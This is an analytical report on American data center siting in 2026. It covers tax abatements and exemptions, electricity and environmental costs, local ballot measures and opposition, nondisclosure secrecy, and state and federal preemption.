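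One campus in Abilene, Texas, received an 85 percent property tax discount for 20 years and employs 57 people, according to *Fifty-Seven Jobs*, Boring's article for a commercial property brokerage. At the average pay of Virginia's data center workers, 57 people would earn $5.7 million a year. In the worked example of a $1 billion campus, an 85 percent abatement costs $6.1 million a year in forgone tax, which would exceed that entire payroll. The largest AI campuses cost many times $1 billion.

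De Soto, Kansas, hopes to avoid the problem of aging servers by collecting a fee on every kilowatt-hour sold within its limits, as well as sales tax on power. In Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*, the mayor expects these to bring in $10 million a year from a proposed 600-megawatt site, even with a ten-year property tax abatement. The city's entire annual budget is now $8.8 million. The revenue would be steadier than equipment tax, but one customer would supply more than half of the enlarged budget.

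### State exemptions and the but-for rate

States offer a different tax break, usually an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. JLARC estimates that the exemption initially saves a company $9 million to $15.5 million on a Virginia data center costing $250 million to $325 million, and saves it money again each time it replaces the equipment.

| State | Sales tax forgone | Period | Source |
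|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $928.6 million | Fiscal 2023 | JLARC |
| Virginia | $1.6 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Brookings |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion | 2025 | Straight Arrow |
| Georgia | $2.5 billion | 2026, projected | Dollars & Sense |
| Texas | $3.3 billion | 2028–29 (two years), projected | Straight Arrow |

Ohio has since paused its exemption. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, has argued that in some states these breaks cost more than the revenue data centers bring in, and opponents in Virginia make the same argument.

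The figures in the table are the tax that companies would have owed on what they bought. They overstate the loss if some of the companies would never have come without the exemption, because the state would not have collected tax on those companies' purchases anyway. Economists therefore estimate the but-for rate, the share of subsidized projects that would not have come without the subsidy. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed the research in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change the decision for somewhere between 2 and 25 percent of the projects that receive them.

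Estimates of how much data center investment depends on tax exemptions vary widely. University of Georgia researchers found that 70 percent of projects would have located in Georgia anyway, according to Dollars & Sense. Virginia's auditors concluded in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment there would not have happened without the exemption, as SDIA's *Loudon Tax Incentives* notes. If the auditors are right, Virginia lost $160 million of the $1.6 billion in sales tax it exempted, because it would have collected that much without the exemption. If the Georgia finding held in Virginia, the state lost $1.1 billion.

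The two states' estimates of what they get back differ even more, though neither exemption pays for itself in state revenue. JLARC puts Virginia's return at 48 cents of state revenue per dollar of exemption, slightly more than the 41 cents its average incentive returns. Boring reports about four cents for Georgia. If returns rise in proportion to the but-for rate, a rate of 90 percent instead of 30 would explain only a threefold difference. The actual difference is twelvefold, so other assumptions must matter too. Georgia's auditors also cut their estimate of permanent jobs from 5,471 to 1,641 after finding a calculation error.

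I would put more weight on Georgia's but-for rate than on Virginia's.

Companies have a reason to tell auditors that a tax break was decisive, and JLARC wrote in 2024 that nobody can determine the exemption's importance precisely. However, California and northern New Jersey, the only large American markets without an exemption or a zero sales tax, both have few data centers for their size. This suggests that exemptions do matter, though other costs could also explain it.

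The size of the incentives is consistent with Georgia's estimate, at least for hyperscale campuses. Brookings reports that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale facilities, where power, land and fiber drive the choice of site. A company is unlikely to accept a later grid connection to save 2 percent. But the newest deals can be far more generous. Meta's $50 billion campus in Louisiana received up to $10 billion in tax breaks, or 20 percent of the investment, according to figures in Route Fifty.

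In counties with colocation facilities, the incentives equal 62 percent of investment. Virginia's sales tax is at most 7 percent, so an exemption on the building alone couldn't account for that figure. Probably the colocation landlord pays for a fairly modest building, while its tenants fill it with servers, claim the exemption on them and replace them every few years, so the incentives become large relative to the construction bill. Subsidies may still sway these facilities more, which is awkward because Brookings finds that these facilities bring smaller gains in employment.

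For a county weighing an abatement, the but-for rate leads to a simple rule. Let T be the full tax, a the share abated and b the chance that the project leaves without the abatement:

revenue with the abatement = (1 − a) × T

expected revenue without it = (1 − b) × T

The abatement raises revenue only if the but-for rate, b, is higher than the abated share, a, so an 85 percent abatement needs a but-for rate above 85 percent. In the worked example, the county gets $21.6 million if it grants the abatement. If it refuses, it can expect $101 million at Georgia's but-for rate and $14 million at Virginia's. A county's rate is probably higher than its state's, because a company can move one county over without leaving the state. Counting wages and other benefits lowers the but-for rate needed to justify the abatement, while counting local harms raises it.

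The county also has to guess b, while the company knows it. In Straight Arrow, Nathan Jensen, who studies these incentives at the University of Texas at Austin, compared the negotiation to a poker game in which the other side can see your hand.

### Electricity

Rising power bills are the best-supported complaint, and the cost spreads well beyond the host county. PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states, holds auctions to pay power plant owners for being available when demand peaks. Utilities cover these payments and pass the cost on to customers. When forecasts of data center demand push up the auction price, existing plants receive the higher price too, so nearly every customer in the region pays more.

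Brookings reports that PJM's supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year and that data centers caused nearly two-thirds of the increase. Boring reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed to data centers $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total from the last four auctions.

This can be true even though JLARC found in 2024 that Virginia's data centers were paying their full share of current costs. Suppose a system costs $100 to supply 100 units of power, and data centers use 20 units and pay $20. If growth forces the utility to build plants that raise the cost to $1.20 a unit, the data centers still pay exactly their share, but households pay 20 percent more for the same power. JLARC expected such an increase, and estimated that a typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. Alvarez and colleagues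 found that past increases in electricity prices also came some time after data centers arrived.

If a utility builds plants and lines for data centers that close early or never open, its other customers may also have to pay for the unused equipment. The risk is greatest for small electric cooperatives, which their customers own, because one data center's unpaid bill could bankrupt a cooperative.

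Some claims about data centers and electricity prices go further than the evidence. American residential electricity rates rose about 32 percent between July 2020 and July 2025, but consumer prices overall rose by about a quarter, so data centers can't account for most of the increase. The claim that electricity costs have nearly quadrupled near some data centers refers to wholesale prices, which are only one part of a household bill. Where a grid has capacity to spare, a new customer can help pay for lines the utility has already built.

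### Water

The harm opponents most often overstate is water use. The writer Andy Masley argues that figures in gallons sound alarming mainly because nobody compares them with other uses. Water use in Minneapolis supports his argument. One downtown data center there uses about 100,000 gallons a day, or 0.5 percent of the water system's spare capacity, according to Route Fifty. In three suburbs on the same system, demand can rise by 10 million gallons a day or more in summer, largely because of irrigation.

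In The Dalles, by contrast, Google was using nearly a third of the city's water. The city sued on Google's behalf to keep that figure secret and gave in after 13 months. The gap between the two cities comes from the size of their water systems as well as their data centers. Alvarez and colleagues found lasting increases in withdrawals for public supply after data centers arrived, so the effect is measurable across many counties, even if it is rarely a crisis.

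In Newton County, Georgia, wells ran dry at homes about 1,000 feet from a Meta data center. City of Linn Valley reports that the residents blame construction for the sediment in their water, and that the facility uses an estimated 500,000 gallons a day. Construction damage would be a separate problem from water use, and would call for testing the wells before digging begins. Cities can also limit water use, as Chandler, Arizona, has done since 2015. Its cap of 115 gallons a day per 1,000 square feet allows a typical 250,000-square-foot data center about 29,000 gallons a day.

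None of these figures include the water that power plants use to generate a data center's electricity, often in another county.

### Air pollution

Backup generators get much of the attention, but in Northern Virginia they produce less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxides and at most 0.1 percent of its carbon monoxide and fine particles, according to JLARC. These regional shares can hide local problems, because diesel generators pollute heavily while they run. Figures from Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid imply that an uncontrolled diesel generator emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as a gas plant. In Quincy, where regulators had permitted roughly 40 generators near an elementary school, a state board ordered a review of the combined health risk.

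The power plants that supply the grid probably do more damage in total. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) multiplies each data center's electricity use by the pollution that one more unit of demand causes in its grid region. The average facility that opened between 2010 and 2023 caused $1.2 million a year in local air pollution damage. The estimate for facilities opening between 2024 and 2030 is $4.9 million a year, mainly because they are about five times larger. These estimates use the grid's 2023 emissions, so they will be too high if the grid gets cleaner.

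If the $1 billion campus in the worked example is one of these newer facilities of about 100 megawatts, its full tax of $7.2 million a year would exceed the $4.9 million in pollution damage, but its abated tax of $1.1 million would not. Most of the people breathing that pollution live near power plants and receive none of the tax.

On-site gas plants place the pollution from generating power in the host community. Opponents of the Tucker County project in West Virginia commissioned a study from a Harvard laboratory, which estimated health damage of $35 million in an average year. Because opponents funded the study, a second estimate would be useful, but even a much lower figure would matter.

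### Noise and land

Neighbors can have good reason to complain about noise even when a data center is within the legal limit. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report levels of 40 to 59 decibels in nearby communities, though from only a few sites. The US Environmental Protection Agency's threshold for outdoor annoyance is a day-and-night average of 55 decibels, which counts night noise as 10 decibels louder than it is. A constant hum therefore reaches the threshold at about 49 decibels.

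Standard meters give little weight to low frequencies, which make up much of a data center's sound. Virginia's noise ordinances are meant for noise such as parties and barking dogs, and carry a maximum civil penalty of $500. JLARC recommended letting localities write low-frequency limits into their zoning rules instead.

The evidence on land is more favorable to the industry. Loudoun assesses data centers at $858 per square foot, compared with $258 for general commercial buildings, so few other uses would bring in as much tax from the same site. County-wide studies find small increases in home values rather than the feared declines, but a county average can't show what happens to the houses next to a data center.

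Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that data centers are not systematically in neighborhoods with lower incomes, more poverty or fewer white residents. Planned data centers are going to areas about one-fifth as densely populated as areas without data centers, so fewer people will hear each one, though those who do will also have fewer votes.

### Who collects and who pays

A host county collects the property tax on a data center, but the cost of powering it is spread across a whole grid region. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the cost of one capacity auction to data centers, or about $97 for each person in the region if customers bear all of it. At that rate, a county of 20,000 people would pay about $1.9 million whether or not it hosted a data center. If it turns down the example campus, it gives up $7.2 million a year and its power bills barely change, because the company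 will probably build elsewhere on the same grid. Every county in the region can therefore gain by accepting a data center, even if the region as a whole would be better off with fewer of them.

State sales tax exemptions widen the gap, because Virginians far from Loudoun help to cover the lost revenue while Loudoun keeps its $1.3 billion. Virginia's exemption cost $928.6 million in fiscal 2023, of which $683 million would have gone to the state and $246 million to local and regional governments. Virginia has responded by taxing the electricity that data centers use, which brings some of the money back to the state.

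Data centers can also bring money to one public body in a town while reducing revenue for another. In Prineville, Oregon, the city government collects millions of dollars a year in electricity fees from Meta's and Apple's data centers. But the companies pay almost no property tax, and the county's schools gave up about $29 million in 2024 as a result, up from $10 million in 2019. Meta has donated a little over $2 million to the school district over a decade.

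Tucker County could end up with the pollution from a gas plant on the site, while state law would send most of the property tax elsewhere.

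## Are host communities saying yes or no, and why?

Whether a host community says yes depends on who decides. A county that keeps its tax rate up can gain financially from a data center, at least on paper, but when American residents voted on data centers in 2026, they nearly always chose limits. Elected officials have been more willing to accept data centers, and many campuses are built without a public fight.

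### Blocked projects and paused permits

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matches the total for all of 2025. Data Center Watch, which sells reports on the political risks facing data centers, also found that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025. It counted 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

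Relae, a climate company, runs a separate tracker of cancellations. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

The sequence 75, 45, 16 doesn't show that opposition is fading, because Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead. The dollar figures are announced budgets, and they overstate the investment lost to the country as a whole, because a company that loses a rezoning vote in one county can often build in the next.

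Pauses have spread faster than cancellations. US localities adopted more than 300 data center bans and moratoriums from 2023 to June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026 (Chang, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026). By early October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a ban or had passed a moratorium, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). If the two counts used similar definitions, about 200 more localities adopted bans or moratoriums in little more than three months.

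The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 500 is a little over 1 percent of them. Most of the others have probably never had an application for a data center, and neither have some of the 500. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for a "mega data center" when it approved a moratorium on them in November, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before developers propose anything.

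Many pauses are also short. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause while it wrote zoning rules. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause 7–5. Officials in Pulaski County, Arkansas, announced that a one-year pause had passed, then retracted the announcement two days later. The ordinance needed ten votes but received eight in favor, with five against and two "present" (Little Rock Public Radio, 2026). A moratorium can be a refusal, but it can also give a county time to negotiate or write a noise rule.

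Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that most bans are in metropolitan areas even though more of the new facilities are going to rural areas. Rural residents may be more willing to host a campus. They may also have fewer organized groups, less notice, or a county government with no planning staff to write a moratorium, and a count of bans can't distinguish between these explanations.

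### The 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters also favored limits in all six measures decided earlier in the year, for a total of 46 out of 47.

| What the November 3 measures would do | Number | Result |
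|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers, or most or large ones | 17 | All passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | All passed |
| Require voter approval, zoning or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| State opposition, without legal force | 2 | Both passed |
| State support, without legal force | 7 | All failed |
| Allow or advance data centers at particular sites | 6 | All failed |
| Require extra reviews of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

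Voters who are unsure about a ballot question often vote no, which can make a town look more hostile than it is. That tendency can't explain these results, because residents approved measures that set limits and rejected measures that gave permission.

The 41 results are not fully independent, because 21 are from Ohio and four of those were rezonings for a single project in Wilmington. Nine of the 40 results against data centers have no legal force. Ohio activists also sought a statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, a threshold many local measures use, but they missed the July deadline for 413,487 signatures.

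On December 1, Clarksville, Arkansas, approved financing for a data center. Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, reports that the two ballot measures together allow up to $55 billion in bonds. They bring the year's count to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, vote later in December.

### Port Washington, Monterey Park and Festus

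In April, Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee, held what Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* describes as the first vote of its kind. The developer Vantage was already building a $15 billion, 670-acre campus there for OpenAI and Oracle. The deal included a $458 million tax increment district, in which a city pays for roads and other works and recovers the cost from the added property tax the project brings.

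A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, gathered 1,000 signatures for an ordinance that requires voter approval for any such district above $10 million. Business groups sued, warning of a "dangerous precedent". City officials largely agreed with them but had to put the question on the ballot. A judge let the vote proceed but warned that a court could still invalidate the result. The ordinance passed with 66 percent of the vote, 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026).

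Port Washington's residents voted to give themselves a veto over large public subsidies, whether for a data center or a factory. The vote did not ban any projects, and it came too late to affect the Vantage campus. Carri Prom, one of the organizers, said the group supports development "that the community understands, supports and has chosen together."

Monterey Park, just east of Los Angeles, went much further. In June its voters approved Measure NDC, which amends the land use section of the city's plan to prohibit data centers. The city government put the question to voters itself, so here officials and residents were on the same side. Neighboring Alhambra passed a full ban in November. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counts at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that California localities had passed or proposed since June.

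In April, residents of Festus, Missouri, voted out every City Council incumbent, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center project, according to *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026). This probably means every incumbent whose seat was up, since many councils stagger their terms. The ballot had no question about data centers, and an election shows residents' views on a project less clearly than a ballot measure does because people vote on many issues at once. New members also can't always undo what the old ones signed. But where the law gives residents no referendum, voting out officials is the only way they can refuse a project.

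Port Washington's county has voted Republican for more than 20 years, and Festus's county voted overwhelmingly Republican in 2024. Monterey Park is in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County.

### The places that said yes

The only November result in the industry's favor came from Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where the developer Applied Digital was already building a campus for Oracle. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a charter amendment that would have required independent reviews, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved other large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The amendment would not have affected the Applied Digital site. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that it would also have applied to other businesses and cost too much for a city of Harwood's size.

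Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, said residents learned of the campus about three weeks before construction began in September 2025 (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Hankey and the mayor of nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements that July. Applied Digital replied that its town halls and one-on-one meetings go well beyond what the law requires.

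Clarksville's vote was also indirect. The bonds pay for a project that the city leases to the developer's companies, which make agreed payments instead of property tax. The measures did not decide whether the data center would be built, as McCauley (2026) notes in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Construction had started months earlier, and opposition appeared only after crews began clearing trees, according to Platt (2026) in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*.

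Both yes votes came from towns where a campus was already under construction. Some voters no doubt wanted it. Others may have decided that it was coming anyway and that the town might as well have the payments, which is acceptance rather than consent. Construction doesn't guarantee a favorable vote, however, as Port Washington showed.

Local governments say yes much more often than voters do. In Festus, Port Washington, Clarksville, Harwood and Wilmington, officials approved projects, or the zoning for them, before residents forced a vote or turned against the officials at an election. Officials also rezoned land for a 600-acre campus in Marana, Arizona, and 838 acres in Frederick County, Maryland. All of these cases became known because a dispute followed. Trackers of opposition don't include campuses that county boards approve without a dispute.

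The building rate is the best sign of how many communities are saying yes. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports, from the firm's own project tracking, that construction starts are still rising sharply despite real delays and moratoriums. Companies that want a site can still find one.

### Would other towns vote the same way?

Towns with ballot measures are not a random sample. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) cites a September count in which citizen petitions had produced 31 of 38 measures and local governing bodies had referred the other seven. A petition requires an organized group, enough signatures, and a law that allows the question.

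Many of the petitions Ballotpedia lists fail before reaching a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a tax incentive. The Marana clerk rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the properties. Only the Joplin shortfall may suggest that opposition was thin, since the other two petitions failed on legal grounds.

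Surveys are useful here because pollsters choose whom to ask. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that Gallup found seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their local area, 48 percent strongly. For the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), researchers asked more than 3,200 adults whether they would favor or oppose a new local data center "to support artificial intelligence". About 65 percent were opposed, 45 percent strongly, and fewer than one in five were in favor. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed.

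These numbers make the ballot results less surprising. Suppose opposition across American towns averages 68 percent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure made up for illustration. About 96 percent of randomly chosen towns would then vote against a data center. With a standard deviation of 15 points, about 88 percent would. The actual record is 46 of 49, or 94 percent. The selection of towns that hold votes therefore probably doesn't explain why the votes go against data centers. Selection matters more for the number of towns that never get to vote.

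*Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90 percent of public comments were negative. If all the other comments were favorable, the ratio of negative to favorable comments was nine to one, while the ratio of opponents to supporters in the Virginia survey was somewhat more than three to one. A board member who judges public opinion from comments at hearings will overestimate the opposition but still be right about which side is larger.

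Poll answers about a hypothetical data center are less firm than votes on a real one. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports a June poll in which few respondents said they knew a lot about data centers. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that views had worsened since January, but that many people were still unsure or unfamiliar with the subject. Opinion has shifted this much in under a year, so it could shift again in either direction.

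### What opponents say

The Virginia researchers also asked people to explain their view in their own words. Opponents most often used "water", "resources" and "environment". "Water" and "power" were by far the most common words among both Democrats and Republicans. Democrats used "environment" more than Republicans did, and the other common words were "resources", "nature", "pollution", "noise" and "jobs".

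This order doesn't match the evidence on harm, which is stronger for power bills than for water. People who know little about the industry are likely to repeat the worry they have heard most. A water shortage is also easier to understand and more frightening than a capacity auction, even if the auction costs the household more.

In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which fits the survey reasonably well. Official documents also list physical effects such as electricity demand, generators, water, traffic, vibration and noise, all cited in Memphis's draft moratorium. Marshalltown's concerns were similar. These lists are weak evidence of motive, because a city needs land-use reasons to withhold permits and its lawyers will provide them whatever the actual motive.

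Secrecy is not among the survey's common words, but organizers emphasize it. Swartz said Harwood's residents had been "blindsided". Petitioners elsewhere in Wisconsin complained that decisions were already in motion before the public caught up. The difference probably arises because most survey respondents were picturing a data center nobody had proposed, so they had no shell company or nondisclosure agreement to be angry about. Someone who finds out about a campus when the trees come down objects to how the decision was made as well as to the campus itself.

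Dislike of AI itself is the hardest motive to measure. Gallup and the Virginia researchers both asked about data centers for AI, so their results can't show how people would feel about the same building if it stored bank records. "AI" isn't among opponents' most common words, but word counts may leave out words that appear in the question.

### How much do jobs matter?

Jobs rank well below water and power among the reasons opponents give for refusing data centers, which suggests that the small number of local jobs is not their main objection. Some opponents who cited jobs may have meant jobs that AI will replace rather than local hiring.

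The unprompted answers are better evidence of what people care about most than another question in the Virginia survey, where economics seems to carry more weight. That question asked how much each of five factors had influenced people's judgment: quality of life, local economic effects, AI development, the environment and local resources. Close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents had considered all five, but it's easy to agree that a listed factor played some part.

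Among supporters, "jobs" was the most common word, followed by "community" and "future". This suggests that jobs are mainly a reason to say yes. If so, residents who don't believe in the jobs have little to weigh against the harms. *A Data Center Promises Jobs in This Black Town* (Wright, 2026) reports that many residents of Clarksdale, Mississippi, a struggling town, doubt a developer's promise of work.

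The reasons people give can therefore understate how much jobs matter. For example, a resident might accept a noisy plant down the road if it employed two of her relatives, but oppose a data center that made the same noise and employed neither. Asked why, she might truthfully say "noise", even though the missing jobs made the difference. A survey could test this directly by describing the same building with 50 jobs to some people and 2,000 to others.

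The ballot measures offer rough evidence that jobs were not voters' main concern. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion data center campus on the site of a former General Motors plant. In November residents voted to require their approval for any project on that site costing more than $450 million. A new car plant would almost certainly exceed that threshold too, despite its thousands of jobs. Port Washington's $10 million threshold would also cover a factory. Voters in both cities knew which project had prompted the measure, so they may not have been thinking about factories. Still, if jobs had been their main concern, an exemption for large employers would have been an obvious addition.

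On this evidence, a shortage of local jobs is a minor stated reason for refusing a data center, though it probably matters more than opponents say. How much more is not yet known. A developer would be wrong to assume that doubling a staff of 50 would change many votes, because the complaints are about water, power and noise.

### Builders, business groups and neighbors

Most of the people who get jobs from a data center are those who build it. If a site averages 1,000 construction workers over 15 months, at $80,000 a year each, they earn $100 million, as much as a permanent staff of 50 at $100,000 a year each would earn in 20 years. Building trades unions therefore have good reason to favor projects that neighbors oppose. In Northern Virginia, data center construction has led one union to enlarge its apprentice courses, while the buildings' hum keeps some residents awake.

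Business groups often side with the builders, as in the Port Washington lawsuit, and so do landowners who want to sell. Councils can split evenly, as in Memphis. In Indianapolis in April, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, a council member who had supported a data center project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

These groups' influence depends on the setting. A union can fill a hearing room with members from three counties, and a developer can meet privately with officials for months. But only registered local voters can vote in a referendum, and many of the electricians live elsewhere. This difference in who takes part partly explains why voters sometimes reject projects that councils approve.

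## Who decides, and does a fair process matter?

No single body approves an entire data center project in the United States. Local governments make most of the decisions about where data centers go, and residents usually hear about a project after the developer has arranged for land and power. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) explains that siting falls mainly to states and localities because each data center sits on a single site. Federal agencies get involved when a project affects federal land or needs a particular kind of power plant or pipeline.

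| Decision | Who makes it | What opponents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Building on land already zoned for it | Planning staff | Very little, unless staff misapply the rules |
| Rezoning or special permit | Elected board or planning commission | Speak at a hearing, sue over procedure, vote members out, in some places force a referendum |
| Local tax abatement | City or county board | Speak at a meeting; in a few places, vote on it |
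| Grid connection and electricity rates | The utility and its state regulator | Submit comments on rates |
| State sales tax exemption | State legislature | Lobby legislators |
| Air and water permits | Usually a state environmental agency | Comment, or appeal on technical grounds |

Electricity regulators can slow a project, but they rarely give neighbors a way to refuse it. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) explains that American utilities hold a local monopoly and in return must serve everyone in their territory. A utility that finds a new campus would endanger supply on the hottest or coldest days can make it wait for new lines or power plants, but cannot turn it away because neighbors dislike it. Some states give an energy commission authority over where large users connect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data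 Centers*, and that can amount to choosing the site.

Zoning is therefore a community's main way to say no, and many localities are strengthening it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, examined 42 local measures for *Before Breaking Ground*, 33 of them from 2026. Several replace by-right approval with a special permit, which requires a public hearing. Residents can speak at a hearing but cannot veto the project. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved a data center 6–2 in front of a high school gym full of opponents, according to City of Linn Valley.

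State law determines whether residents can overrule the board. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents sought a November referendum on a 2,614-acre data center zone that the county council had approved. The Maryland Supreme Court blocked the referendum, ruling that zoning ordinances cannot be put to a referendum and that the ballot question was also unclear.

Courts are the last resort, and they mostly consider whether officials followed the rules, so a resident worried about noise has good reason to sue over a procedural error such as inadequate public notice. In 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals voided Prince William County's approval of up to 37 data centers beside homes and a Civil War battlefield because the board hadn't complied with the state's public notice law.

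Developers sue too. Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, argues in Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) that small towns approve projects they don't want because they can't afford the lawsuit that would follow a refusal. His bill would protect towns that refuse.

### Nondisclosure agreements and The Dalles

A hearing is useful only if people know what it is about. Shell companies and nondisclosure agreements hide the buyer, and the application may not mention a data center at all. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) summarizes tips published by Cuyahoga County, Ohio, to help local officials recognize a data center proposal. Warning signs include phrases such as "light industrial" or "technology park", an applicant that is a limited liability company, and unusually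 high demand for power and water.

Companies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy, because landowners would raise their prices if they knew that Google or Amazon was buying. That reason no longer applies once the company has signed contracts to buy the land, which it can do before the rezoning hearing. Water use, power demand and tax terms don't affect land prices in the same way.

The Dalles, Oregon, fought to keep Google's water use secret long after the company had bought land and built data centers there. When The Oregonian asked for the figure, the city refused, calling it a trade secret. The county's district attorney ordered the city to release it, but in 2021 the city sued the newspaper instead. While the case was pending, the city council approved an agreement with Google on water for new data centers. Residents who wanted to comment on the agreement couldn't find out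 how much water the existing ones used. The city released the figure only when it settled the case, after the council had voted. Google has since published water use for its individual sites, which weakens the city's claim that the figure was a trade secret.

Secrecy can continue after the deal. The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements between local governments and developers and had to file public records requests to get nine of them.

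### State governments override towns in both directions

Preemption means that a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to decide. West Virginia's 2025 law is a strong example. According to the state's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025), it covers data centers with at least 90 megawatts of computing load once the commerce secretary has certified them. The statute, the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise, lighting or land use rules to a certified site and from inspecting its construction. The state building code still applies, and the owner still pays local service fees. But the department that certifies a project must also help it get built, and the section that removes local noise rules doesn't replace them with a state noise rule.

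Morganne Tenney, whose job as executive director of the Putnam County Development Authority is to attract business, also had "apprehensions" about the limits on counties and the tax provisions even after the bill passed, according to MetroNews' *Local officials still question property tax split, zoning restrictions on data center* (2025).

In late May 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul called data center siting "a local decision for municipalities", according to French's *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium* (2026). On June 4 the legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). On July 14 Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses permits for facilities of 50 megawatts or more while the state writes rules, and is the first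 statewide moratorium in the country.

Hochul attributed the change to the scale of the 30 applications then pending (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). She was also running for reelection and made the pause a centerpiece of her campaign. The announcement promised a pause of up to one year, but the order itself sets no deadline for the main study, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). In early December the legislature's stricter bill was still on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

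Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, pausing those over 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Mills would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in Jay. The mill had supplied about 22 percent of the town's tax base. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills) gives the data center's expected staff as at least 100, which works out to at most $5.5 million of investment per permanent job. Mills cited strong local support, based on letters from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. The letters show that local leaders supported the project, but they are weaker evidence of what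 residents wanted.

New York's statewide pause overrides towns that want a data center, just as West Virginia's law overrides towns that don't. Towns left to decide for themselves may refuse too often, because the noise falls on a few streets while people everywhere use the computing. That is a reasonable argument for West Virginia's law. Towns may also accept too often, because they keep the property tax while a whole grid region pays for the power plants. That is a reasonable argument for New York's pause, and the stronger of the two, because a state that overrules the neighbors could still limit the noise they have to live with.

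### Could Congress overrule a county?

The federal government has moved to speed up its own permits, but local governments can still refuse projects. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to move faster on data centers and their power infrastructure. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting builders start some construction before they have a federal air permit, according to News From The States. The legislative tracking firm MultiState notes that the executive orders don't override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

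In May 2025, the House passed a ban on state and local AI rules. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the ban would have stopped localities from restricting AI data centers. The group campaigns against Republicans, and a court might have read the text more narrowly. The Senate later dropped the provision. A December 2025 executive order called for a federal law to override state AI laws, with an exception for state data center laws. The order also has agencies look for funds to withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", with no exception for data center laws.

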